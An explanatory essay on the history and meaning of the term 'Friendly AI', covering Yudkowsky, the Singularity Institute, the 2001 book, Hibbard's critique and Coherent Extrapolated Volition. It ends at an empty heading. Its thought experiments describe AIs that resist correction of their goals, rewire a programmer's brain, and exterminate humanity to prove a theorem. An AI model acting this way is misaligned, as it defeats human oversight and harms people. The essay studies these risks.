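# "Friendly AI": the technical term and the everyday word

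## Where the term came from and what "friendly" ordinarily means

Friendly AI, or FAI, is artificial intelligence that reliably benefits human beings and does not harm them. The term also refers to the field that studies how to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term around 2000, the year he and two others founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the theory in June 2001. Writers on the risks of very powerful AI used the term for about fifteen years before switching to "alignment".

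In Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI", "friendly" describes what a powerful machine does to people's lives. The name easily misleads newcomers because it suggests a cheerful robot that enjoys your company. According to the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate, "fun to hang out with" or even sentient. A machine that prevented epidemics and never communicated with anyone could qualify.

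### The Singularity Institute, SL4 and LessWrong

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was arguing about superhuman AI on internet mailing lists as a teenager. *AI Risk and Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the theory of Friendly AI to an online debate in 1998. Yudkowsky thought that the philosopher Max More, who took part in the debate, had underestimated how different from humans an AI would probably be. He began a long paper in reply, "Coding a Transhuman AI", and the theory grew out of that paper.

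In May 2000 Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which focuses on nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, and they discussed starting their own group. They founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its first official mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant this literally. In a 2001 notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to build and teach the AI that would become the first to exceed human intelligence. This would bring about the "Singularity", the point at which minds greater than ours begin to drive events. The institute also planned to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects, but the word mainly described the AI that this very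 small charity intended to build. Muehlhauser, who was running the institute when he wrote his history, concedes that for many years it was little more than a vehicle for Yudkowsky's research.

Most early discussion of Friendly AI took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky launched in February 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had drawn up of future technologies, from the familiar to the extremely strange. Level four included superintelligence. A notice from the Foresight Institute invited readers to find the highest level they could face with "calm acceptance". The scale measured composure, and as a commenter on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* pointed out, a person can be comfortable discussing a wild scenario without expecting it to happen. SL4 was a moderated list for people already at ease with such ideas, and the announcement of its first live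 chat, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, warned that the list usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". That preference suited a technical term but did little to help outsiders who took the term at face value.

From 2006 to 2009 Yudkowsky wrote almost daily about reasoning, ethics and AI for a blog called Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 he used those posts to start a group blog, LessWrong. The message *everything-list and the Singularity* quotes the site's description of itself as "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". That description doesn't mention AI, but the institute counted LessWrong as part of its work. In a review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute called the site a key venue for recruitment and an introduction to the clear thinking that safe AI would require. Much of the jargon around Friendly AI reached a wider public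 through LessWrong.

### The life of the term

The everyday word came first. In September 2000 Yudkowsky was taking part in an online thread with the title "Why would AI want to be friendly?", and by 24 October he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had traded comments on "Friendly AI" on SL4. The main dates after that are these:

- September 2000: Yudkowsky broke off from "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a small subpaper.
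- 16 January 2001: he put the unfinished section online.
- 18 April 2001: he circulated a full draft for comment. The subpaper had by then grown to about twice the length of the rest of the paper, as Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told his readers.
- 15 June 2001: the institute released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* as a separate work.
- May 2004: Yudkowsky revised the theory in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", at first under the title "Collective Volition". It proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.
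- 2008: Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with a chapter by Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Muehlhauser calls it his classic article on the need for Friendly AI.
- From about 2015: researchers replaced "Friendly AI" with "AI alignment", by the account of the Alignment Forum.

Use of the term declined unevenly. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading textbook, mentioned Friendly AI for the first time. By early 2010 the institute had replaced "friendly" with "safe" in its mission statement, though it still used the term elsewhere. In April 2013, a few months after renaming itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it announced that it would put less effort into publicity and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI.

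### Why the goals of one machine seemed to matter so much

The institute had superintelligent machines in mind when it used the word "friendly", which would be too grand for a well-behaved spam filter. *Creating Friendly AI* defines superintelligence in its glossary as a level of ability enormously beyond the human one. It distinguishes a weak form, which is human thought at far higher speed, from a strong form, in which the gap between the machine and a human resembles the one between a human and a chimpanzee.

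A seed AI is a hypothetical means of reaching superintelligence. When Yudkowsky announced a new version of his paper in May 2000, he used "seed AI" for a self-improving AI, a program that can understand and rewrite its own design. Each rewrite makes the program more capable, and so better at the next rewrite. It may also acquire more hardware, and transistors already work much faster than neurons. Yudkowsky advised designers to plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and he thought a very rapid rise was both the most likely case and the one with the highest stakes. The first AI to undergo it would develop nanotechnology and still more advanced technologies, and would hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

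If that is right, people could not count on outvoting the machine, bargaining with it or switching it off, and their fate would depend on its goals. They also could not count on correcting those goals later. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's short introduction for the public, describes a self-modifying car-factory AI whose one fixed goal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides to switch to red, the AI predicts that a new goal would lead it to paint fewer cars green. That is a worse outcome by its current goal, so it resists the change. The institute thought that designers could avoid this problem with modest effort by having the AI treat its goals as possibly mistaken, but they would have to do so while it was still too weak to resist.

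The argument also depends on the premise that intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Yudkowsky had once assumed something close to the opposite. In November 2000 he admitted to having been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. If moral truths exist, and any sufficiently clever mind discovers and obeys them, then a designer has little to worry about. Once he gave up that assumption, giving an AI good goals became an engineering problem.

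Others expected AI to improve more slowly. Yudkowsky reported in October 2000 that Goertzel imagined an AI that gradually grew more intelligent while operating within a human economy. The economist Robin Hanson later argued for a more gradual change too. In their view, the first advanced AI would have rivals, customers and time to be corrected, so its initial goals would determine much less of what happens. Yudkowsky answered that AI should be overdesigned, like a bridge that is built for tanks and can therefore carry a minivan. He reasoned that an AI that stays Friendly with absolute power will probably stay Friendly when it runs the traffic lights. He also argued that a traffic system is responsible for a few million lives and a superintelligence for billions, so a 0.1% chance of a superintelligence deserves about as much weight as the certainty of a traffic system. He did not mean the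 figure strictly, only as an illustration that stakes count along with probabilities.

This reply requires only that a fast takeoff be possible. The stronger claim, that one machine's goals would decide the future of humanity, requires a fast takeoff to happen. The institute judged the timing poorly. In 2001 it believed that true AI could arrive in ten years, which it admitted was not a cautious estimate, and true AI had not arrived by 2011. That error weakens the forecast more than it weakens the case for preparing.

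The remaining idea is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing the traits of humans or other evolved animals to minds in general. People have only ever dealt with other people, so they assume an unfamiliar mind works like a human one. The stock example is expecting a machine that is attacked to want revenge, as a person would. The urge to retaliate is a complex trait that evolved over a very long time, and according to the Alignment Forum's summary of the 2001 book, a young AI might never think of retaliating unless someone had programmed it to. *What is Friendly AI?* compares hoping that such traits will appear in source code by themselves to expecting pepperoni pizzas to grow on palm trees.

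People can make this error in either direction. Someone who expects human malice guards against rebellion and speeches of self-justification, as in *The Terminator*, and may overlook a machine that does harm without ill will. Yudkowsky reports that in 2000 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described an AI that wipes out humanity to prevent interference with its work on the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers. Someone who expects human kindness neglects to build it into the machine. The word "friendly" encourages this second mistake because most of the friendly things a reader has met were people.

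### What people ordinarily mean by "friendly"

English speakers use the word in at least five ways, and a machine could fit one of them without fitting the rest.

"Friendly" most commonly describes a warm manner. A friendly receptionist smiles and asks about your journey. The word has this sense in "Friendly chat is not only permitted, but encouraged", on the web page for the SL4 chat room, where it is capitalized only because it starts the sentence. A swindler can also be friendly in this sense, because the word describes only outward manner.

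"Friendly" can also mean fond of someone, as when two neighbors have been friendly for years. In this sense the word describes a feeling and a relationship, usually mutual. The neighbors can be gruff and still be friendly in this way.

"Friendly" can also mean easy to use. A user-friendly camera has few buttons and clear labels. The SL4 page has a related example too, in its warning that the chat room is only "sometimes newbie-friendly". This sense doesn't imply that a device likes its user or is safe for other people, since a weapon can be made more user-friendly without becoming any safer for the person it is aimed at.

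Soldiers use "friendly forces" to mean troops on their own side, whatever those troops are like as people. Friendly forces can still harm their own side, and "friendly fire" is the term for attacks that hit it by mistake.

Finally, a label on a tin of tuna may call the fish "dolphin-friendly", meaning that the crew caught it by a method meant to spare dolphins. The crew may have no opinion of dolphins. "Friendly" here refers only to an effect, or lack of one, on a particular kind of creature.

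This last sense, as in "dolphin-friendly", is the closest to Friendly AI. It concerns consequences rather than manner or feeling, and it names the party that must not be harmed. The institute sometimes used the same construction, as with "provably human-friendly" AI in its review of 2009. But there are two differences. A Friendly AI must do people good, while dolphin-friendly fishing only has to leave dolphins alone. Unlike a tin of tuna, a Friendly AI also makes plans and acts on them, possibly with immense power and for a very long time, so its good effects have to come from its own goals. In this second respect it looks more like friendly forces, who act on our behalf, except that it needs no enemy and that good intentions would not be enough if it carried them out badly.

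An ordinary reader would have had difficulty working this out from the early texts. *What is Friendly AI?* opens by defining a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity, which is the sense of "friendly" in "dolphin-friendly tuna". The same sentence also calls it "nice rather than hostile", which is the everyday sense, as in a friendly neighbor.

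## How the Singularity Institute first defined Friendliness in 2001

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which is about 280 pages long, defines Friendliness more than once. The second page gives a short working definition, and the FAQ and the glossary at the back give an intuitive one in everyday words. The most ambitious definition comes about 175 pages in, under the heading "The Actual Definition of Friendliness". The definitions differ in substance as well as in precision, and the everyday word "friendly" still appears where a reader might expect the technical term.

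### The opening definition and the glossary's three senses

The opening definition describes Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that have advanced far enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A chess program falls short of that threshold because its plans concern only the board. The term has no upper limit and also covers AIs "perhaps far beyond" the threshold. Yudkowsky therefore held that designers must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such a safeguard fails once the AI becomes clever enough.

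The definition concerns an AI's behavior and allows any internal design, so copying the human instincts for friendship is one of many options. In a deliberately silly example, Yudkowsky said he would accept an AI that always chose the first option in alphabetical order, if it behaved well and continued to do so as it rewrote itself. He cared about internal design only because he knew of no other way to get coherent behavior than a mind that models the world and predicts the results of its actions.

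The glossary separates three uses of "Friendly AI":

- the field of study concerned with producing such actions;
- an AI that someone designed to be Friendly, which within the book means an AI with the particular architecture that Yudkowsky describes;
- an AI that is Friendly at the moment.

A team might follow the design closely, make a single mistake and build a machine that kills people, while a team that ignored the design might get lucky. A reader of the glossary's own sample sentences can easily slip from one meaning to another. If the term means an AI built to Yudkowsky's plan, "A Friendly AI would have probabilistic supergoals" is true by definition. (Supergoals are the goals an AI pursues for their own sake.) If the term means any AI that in fact behaves well, the same sentence is a substantial claim about engineering and needs an argument. His warning that the first AI to improve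 itself very rapidly "had better be a Friendly AI" concerns actual behavior, because a good design wouldn't help anyone if the machine had gone wrong.

### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky also used "Friendship" as a technical term in the book. It means whatever implements Friendliness inside an AI, including its goals, knowledge and architecture, rather than companionship. He divided the work of building it into three problems. Friendship content is what the AI needs to make a particular decision correctly, just as a child needs to know that hitting is wrong. Friendship acquisition is the ability to learn such content, as when a child works out from a scolding that biting is wrong too. Friendship structure is what makes the AI want to learn it, like whatever makes a child glad of the scolding.

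Yudkowsky thought people argued far too much about content, which he called "the icing on the cake". He reasoned that any AI clever enough to be dangerous must already be able to learn, so he expected the general problem of learning to be solved by the time such an AI existed. The only question specific to Friendly AI was whether the AI would want to learn this content.

He illustrated structure with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

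- In the first, the AI's goals are fixed, and it refuses correction just as the car-factory AI did.
- In the second, the designers have added a patch, and the AI now aims at the programmer's satisfaction with its goals. It offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.
- In the third, the AI regards its goals as an attempt to capture what a sane programmer wants. It accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest.
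- In the fourth, the AI has learned that a ten-second delay costs little and a mistake of this kind costs a great deal, so it asks first.

The AI misunderstands "love" equally badly all four times. Only the structure changes, and with it the outcome.

The technique behind the better outcomes is "external reference semantics". The AI holds its goals as uncertain beliefs about something outside itself, labeled "Friendliness", and treats what the programmers type as evidence about it. In Yudkowsky's numerical example, there are 100,000 equally likely possible worlds, and some action X is Friendly in 90,000 of them. In 72,000 of those the programmer says so, in 17,991 the programmer says nothing, and in 9 the programmer mistakenly calls X unFriendly. In the remaining 10,000 worlds X is unFriendly, and the programmer will very likely object. Even if the programmer objects in only half of these,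 the AI would meet an objection in 5,009 worlds, and X would be Friendly in just 9 of them. A single objection would therefore cut the AI's confidence that X is Friendly from 90% to about 0.2%. An AI that reasons this way has no motive to resist correction, because correction helps it learn what is Friendly.

The arithmetic protects people only if the AI treats the typing as evidence of something else. Yudkowsky warned that in a careless version, whatever signal adjusts the probabilities becomes the AI's true goal, and the AI pursues it much as the AI in the second dialogue went after the programmer's brain. Even a careful version must specify what the typing is evidence of.

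His provisional answer was "volition-based Friendliness". The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to do something about any it finds, and should try to fulfill people's requests. He suspected that individual choice might be all that mattered, in which case death would be wrong only to the extent that somebody did not want to die. But he did not want to build that guess into the AI permanently. A fully Friendly AI would have to handle any moral question that a human could answer.

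### The everyday word and the 95% test

The glossary entry for "Friendliness", which begins with the word "Intuitively", defines it as whatever an AI does or brings about that would strike a human as kind and well-meaning, or "friendly, rather than unfriendly". The FAQ has almost the same wording, and *What is Friendly AI?* had a shorter version six weeks earlier. This definition is circular, since it explains Friendliness as what people would call friendly, and a reader who did not already understand the everyday word would learn little from it.

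Yudkowsky knew that the word "Friendly" left many cases open. He wrote that if you asked twenty futurists what a perfectly Friendly AI would do, you would get twenty answers. Most scenarios in which an AI kills a human count as unFriendly, but he asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's informed request.

He thought some disagreements were really about facts. In his example, the inhabitants of an imaginary planet fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favor the right and the Sinisters the left, but both factions want fewer accidents, and each believes its side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller could find out which side is safer and direct the cars accordingly. Its programmers would not need to choose a faction or give it a separate instruction for every possible situation.

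Yudkowsky had a reply to people who doubted that anyone could define Friendliness. Almost everyone can tell a computer mouse from a keyboard, he argued, even though a clever arguer may be able to prove that a description of the mouse also fits the keyboard. In the same way, if 95% of the Earth's population can agree that an AI wiping out the human species is more or less a bad thing from their own point of view, the programmers have at least one definite target. He added that his critics relied on this agreement themselves, because someone who asks "But what if the AI interprets that to mean this?" has chosen an interpretation that horrifies everyone in the audience.

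This is a good answer to the charge that the word is meaningless, because a word can have clear cases even if it also has borderline ones. It helps much less with the borderline cases. Agreement about extinction gives no guidance on the doctor's injection, where people who know how to use the word "friendly" disagree. The 95% figure was Yudkowsky's own estimate, not based on a survey. He regarded it as a bare minimum and believed much closer agreement was achievable.

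He also acknowledged that one of his usual summaries of Friendliness, which included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", was meant to make sense to his fellow humans and not to a young AI. Human readers fill the gaps in such a phrase with judgment they already have. A machine would need that judgment too, and could not get it from the everyday word "friendly".

### An AI that kills everyone to prove a theorem

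Yudkowsky's standard test case was the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", which is similar to Minsky's Goldbach story. He recalled first hearing this version from Minsky too. The Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when he wrote, is a statement about a mathematical function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. In the story, somebody asks an AI to solve it. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged into the most efficient possible computer, and exterminates humanity in the process.

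This is plainly a failure by the opening definition, whatever the AI's manner or motives. The AI has no grudge and is working on the problem it was given. The case also passes the 95% test. Yudkowsky observed that the story alarms people only because everyone, including the skeptic who tells it, knows the behavior is unfriendly.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways an AI asked for a proof could end up destroying the solar system. In one, the AI has Friendly supergoals and works on the problem as a favor to the person who asked. Destroying the solar system would defeat that purpose, since it would kill the person waiting for the proof. Yudkowsky compared this to putting on your shoes before your socks. An AI could make the error by failing to look far enough ahead. As a crude precaution, he suggested that it check how many grams of matter a plan will affect and think much harder about the consequences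 if the number is large. He also argued that an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system would notice the problem, and that smaller errors of the same type would show up in the laboratory first.

In the other, the programmers make solving the Riemann hypothesis the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". A person who wants a proof wants it for some further reason, and not badly enough to kill six billion people. When programmers give the machine as an end what is only a means for them, they leave out that context. More computing power helps with many goals, so a machine with no goal of preserving the solar system would convert it into computing hardware even for a very small gain.

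More intelligence helps when the AI seeks the proof as a favor, because a smarter AI notices the mistake sooner, but it makes things worse when the proof is the only goal, because a smarter AI pursues it more effectively. The reassurance about laboratory errors is also weaker in the second case, because the AI may look like a diligent mathematician while it is too weak to take everybody's atoms, and taking them would not be a mistake by its own standards.

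### "The Actual Definition of Friendliness"

Everyday agreement could identify the catastrophe, but Yudkowsky wanted something that an AI could eventually work out for itself and that did not depend on who had programmed it. His longer definition relies on the idea of a "shaper", a cause of someone's moral opinions. Examples include the belief that all people count equally and the more basic habit of demanding a reason before treating one person differently from another. He wanted the AI to absorb the programmers' shapers along with their conclusions, so that it could correct the conclusions. If a programmer reaches a moral conclusion from a sound principle and a false belief about the world, the AI can keep the principle, replace the false belief and draw a better conclusion.

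But programmers have odd opinions, so the definition has to specify which parts of a human mind should count. Yudkowsky divided the mind into three layers.

- The panhuman layer consists of the complex evolved mechanisms that at least 99% of people have, leaving aside those with neurological disorders. He argued that such mechanisms must be nearly universal, because they depend on many genes working together and evolution can build on a gene reliably only once almost everyone carries it.
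- The Gaussian layer consists of differences in degree, such as levels of ability or the strength of an emotion. It takes its name from the bell curve along which such quantities usually fall.
- The personality layer holds everything else, including a person's beliefs and the ideas picked up from other people.

Nearly everyone can get angry (the panhuman layer), some people get angrier than others (the Gaussian layer), and what they get angry about depends largely on their beliefs (the personality layer). Yudkowsky wanted the AI's final philosophy to rest on the first two layers and use nothing from the original programmer's personality layer. He called this "programmer independence".

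The next step is to combine different people's preferences. Yudkowsky treated each possible state of affairs as a point in a space, and a person's preference as a cloud in that space, dense where the preference is strongly satisfied and thin where it is barely satisfied. He then overlaid the clouds of all humanity. If people want roughly the same thing, the combined cloud is slightly larger but still has a clear center, and he counted whatever lies squarely in that center as grounded in humanity. By contrast, if the AI's philosophy recognizes an ability as good, the AI takes that ability to the top of the human range or well past it.

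He argued that selfish wants "tend to cancel out" in this process because each person's selfishness centers on a different person. Altruism builds up, especially when people express it in terms they expect others to accept. He compared the difference to that between incoherent light and a laser.

Yudkowsky then illustrated fairness with two children dividing a candy bar. One says that he should get all of it, and the other says that they should split it evenly. Giving the first child three-quarters would be a compromise, but Yudkowsky denied that it would be fair. He concluded that there is a bottom level of fairness that people should not settle by compromise, and that a majority vote of humanity decides what it is. If 95% of people think that equal shares are fair, and each of the remaining 5% thinks it fairer to receive the entire solar system, the 5% do not change the result.

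He named the outcome "programmer-independent normative altruism". The AI would start with volition-based Friendliness and behave accordingly while it worked toward the final version. Ideally every competent project would arrive at the same answer. Failing that, the solution had to meet three requirements:

- Definitional feasibility: the solution must converge at least as far as human intuitions already do. At least 95% of people would probably agree that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unFriendly, and that much agreement is enough to tell a Friendly AI from, say, an AI that values cats.
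- Navigational feasibility: the solution must be at least as good as one that any living human would develop, or any human mind that had moved into a computer and improved itself to superintelligence. Any remaining difference in risk should be small next to the danger of waiting, for example from biological warfare or military nanotechnology.
- Normative political feasibility: what any individual could gain or lose from the points still undecided must be tiny compared with what everyone gains, or else too unpredictable to fight over.

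The 95% test thus reappears inside the technical definition, as its lowest acceptable standard.

### Do selfish wants really cancel?

Suppose that each of N people gives a weight *s* to their own welfare and a weight *a* to everybody's welfare, including their own. If we add up these wants, each person's welfare receives *s* from that person and *a* from each of the N people, for a total of *s* + N*a*. This total is the same for everyone, so the sum favors nobody. With six billion people, about the population of the Earth in 2001, the altruistic part, N*a*, is larger than the selfish part, *s*, whenever *a* exceeds one six-billionth of *s*.

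Yudkowsky's conclusion holds on these assumptions. Shared concern outweighs the selfish wants, but they are still there, so "cancel" is the wrong word. His comparison with light is more accurate, since a thousand light sources out of step are still a thousand times as bright as one, but a thousand in step can be a million times as bright.

The result depends heavily on how the AI describes what people want. If it records that John wants more for John and Sally wants more for Sally, their wants differ and the cloud is thin. If it records that each wants "more for me", their wants are identical, and selfishness becomes one of the most widely shared traits in the panhuman layer. A possible answer draws on Yudkowsky's observation that when John says "Look out for John Doe", Sally hears advice to look out for herself, so John cannot recruit her with a purely selfish principle. People who argue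 about morality therefore appeal to principles that hold for everyone. This may be a good reason to leave "more for me" out of morality, but the exclusion would then come from a rule about what counts as a moral principle, not from combining people's wants.

Prejudices are a harder case because many people can share the same one. Yudkowsky imagined someone proposing that an AI should give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames start with "p", on the grounds that they are responsible for 90% of all mime performances. If most of humanity agreed, their clouds would overlap and the center would be clear. His remedy was for the AI to require a reason for unequal treatment, check the claim about mimes and discard it if it was false. That would deal with a prejudice that depends on a mistake, but not obviously with one that people still held after learning the facts, and in either case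 the protection comes from the shapers.

It is similarly hard to decide what counts as a person's wants. Yudkowsky believed that bodily desires are almost entirely self-centered and that social desires divide about evenly between the selfish and the altruistic. He argued that people evolved to talk far more altruistically than this because fair-sounding principles win allies, and a talent for rationalization lets people avoid acting on them. An AI that judged people's wants by their conduct would therefore find much less altruism than one that judged by their professed principles. He wanted the AI to trust the principles and distrust the rationalization, and he said it must start out with that preference, though he thought it didn't matter where the preference came from. The altruism the AI ends up with would therefore come partly from its programmers.

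If one child claims the whole candy bar and the other proposes an even split, averaging their positions gives the first child three-quarters, a division Yudkowsky rejected. He therefore used a vote at the bottom level, while allowing that compromise might settle the levels above it. But two children's votes would tie, so the judgment that an even split is fair comes from the reader. A vote of all humanity would give a definite answer, though a large majority can be wrong about fairness. Yudkowsky defended the procedure by saying it should seem fair to anyone who is not in the 5%.

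The procedure gives good protection against the danger that the AI might favor its programmers or some other small group, but the case that it would produce altruism is much weaker.

### Hibbard's objection and the reply

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, also criticized the dependence on starting assumptions in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which he dated 9 May and posted to SL4 and another mailing list. The guidelines, a short companion to the book, used terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". Hibbard complained that neither the guidelines nor the book defined these terms rigorously, leaving their meaning to "programmers" or to the AI itself.

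Hibbard also objected to the timing of the long definition. To separate most people's minds into layers and combine them, an AI would have to know those people extremely well, which he thought would take superintelligence. Until then it would have to learn from other values that the programmers chose. He expected wealthy organizations to own the most powerful machines, and he worried that they could give the undefined words whatever meaning suited them, such as profit or military power. He wanted a public movement and government regulation to prevent this.

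In the 2001 book, Yudkowsky answered the question "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" with "Absolutely nobody!" The AI was supposed to use its programmers as a source of evidence and then outgrow them. If a programmer felt sure that something was wrong but could not fully explain why, the AI would treat the statement as a pointer to whatever had caused it in the programmer's mind. That cause is a physical fact, which a sufficiently advanced brain scan could in principle reveal. In the meantime, the AI would rely on volition-based Friendliness. This design would give an honest team a way to correct its errors, but it could not stop a dishonest team from supplying different starting values.

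Yudkowsky answered Hibbard the next day and conceded that the book was "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He agreed that it would also have to specify how to teach the AI. He thought a young Friendly AI should not be meddling in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own.

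He did not accept the political worry. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it a set that represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something "so small and mean". Everyone else, he thought, would get the definitions wrong and destroy themselves along with the rest of the world. His prediction that others would fail is an argument about engineering, but he offered little evidence for his hope that skilled people would not misuse their ability.

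In his answer to Yudkowsky on 11 May, Hibbard argued that a young AI with little access to the world could hardly study the large numbers of people whom the definition required it to understand. He preferred to start with clear values, namely simple measures of human happiness, and let the AI elaborate them as it learned. Yudkowsky replied on 29 May to a version that measured happiness by facial expressions, voices and body language. He wrote that quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy this measure, and that it would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people with them.

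Yudkowsky rewrote the definition in 2004. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) agreed that the newer theory no longer relied on undefined terms like "valid", "good" and "mistaken", but he thought it left other objections unanswered and introduced new problems.

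## Friendliness as humane values, from 2004 onward

In 2001, the everyday definition of Friendliness counted an action as Friendly if it would seem kind to people as they are. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) instead based the standard on people as they would like to be, so an onlooker might dislike what a Friendly AI did and still be wrong to call it unFriendly.

The paper begins with a "misleading terminology alert". Yudkowsky warns that he still calls the machine an "Artificial Intelligence" or "superintelligence", although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. An optimization process is anything that steers events toward some outcomes rather than others. Natural selection does this without a mind, so the longer name makes it harder to picture a companion, though it keeps the word "Friendly".

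He also separated Friendliness from FAI theory, which the 2001 book had often treated as one. "Friendliness is the end; FAI theory is the means", he wrote, comparing them to wanting to fly to London and explaining how a Boeing 747 works. A project would have to keep an AI's goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. It would also have to frame a goal that did not automatically wipe out the human species, which he called the hard part. The remaining task, Friendliness, was choosing "something nice to do with the AI", which he considered about midway in difficulty between the other two. The paper deals almost entirely with that choice, and describes what success would be without explaining how to build the machine.

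### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A, but the person he asks knows that it is in box B.

Handing over box A would respect Fred's decision, but he would be disappointed when he opened it. He would have asked for box B if he had known one simple fact. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A. He thought anyone who found a genie in a bottle should leave it locked away unless it considered volitions as well as decisions.

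The example shows only that doing exactly what someone asks can fail to help them, not what a helper should do. Yudkowsky listed several options, including telling Fred, letting him look inside, giving him box B, secretly moving the diamond, and letting him learn from his mistake. A friend might approve of some of these and resent others.

It is also an easy case, because the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who doesn't. Yudkowsky then imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asked what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. But some of his present wishes already apply. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

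Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far such guesswork can go. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if you offered one and complain if you didn't.

### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky's view in May 2004 was that a Friendly AI should start by carrying out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. He defined CEV in what he called "poetic terms", and then explained each phrase:

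- "Knew more": correct people's factual mistakes, as with Fred and the diamond.
- "Thought faster": work out what they would conclude with more time and more intelligence.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": take account of the ways in which they would like to change.
- "Had grown up farther together": model people as they would develop in one another's company, rather than alone in a padded cell.
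- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, leave the options open and wait for people to decide.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": act where there is strong agreement. This is not a simple majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": leave out any desire that a person would not want the AI to count.
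- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": let the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

The 2001 definition divided the human mind into layers and discarded one, whereas CEV starts with the whole person and uses that person's own ideals to determine what to discard.

Yudkowsky intended CEV only as a first step, mainly to find out what arrangement humanity would prefer, possibly something other than an AI. Two days after writing the essay, he realized that he had confused this starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world. He left the correction in the published text, along with a remark that he might scrap the idea in 2005.

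### Fred, Steve and the word "humane"

The clause about the people we wish we were matters most morally, and Yudkowsky illustrated it with a hypothetical murder. Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up the rest. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred's hope to be free of hatred will outlast his belief in celestial beings, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He was asking only whether the murder would help Fred, and added that he, Yudkowsky, would refuse to commit it in any case.

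He used "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we, as humans, wish we were. For example, Fred's hatred is human, but his wish to be free of it is humane.

The case turns out well because of the ideals Yudkowsky gave Fred. If Fred instead admired hatred, saw his occasional pity for Steve as a weakness and hoped to outgrow it, the same procedure would remove the pity, and his volition would favor the murder even more firmly than his decision did. Nobody would call this second Fred humane in the ordinary sense of "compassionate". Yudkowsky, however, uses "humane" to cover whatever ideals people have, so it implies compassion only if their ideals do. Readers can therefore misread "humane" in much the same way as "friendly".

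Steve would still have some protection, because he and many others would object and the AI acts only where people's wishes cohere. But this protection would fail if most people's ideals were bad. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility". He sensed that most people do wish to be better, but he called that reasoning worthless because it rested on intuition alone.

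He nevertheless refused to build in a bias toward compassion. The judgment that compassion is better than hatred comes from human minds, he argued, so an AI that extrapolates human minds should find it there. If it doesn't, programmers who insert the judgment are imposing their own values on everybody else.

### The wording from 2010 to 2014

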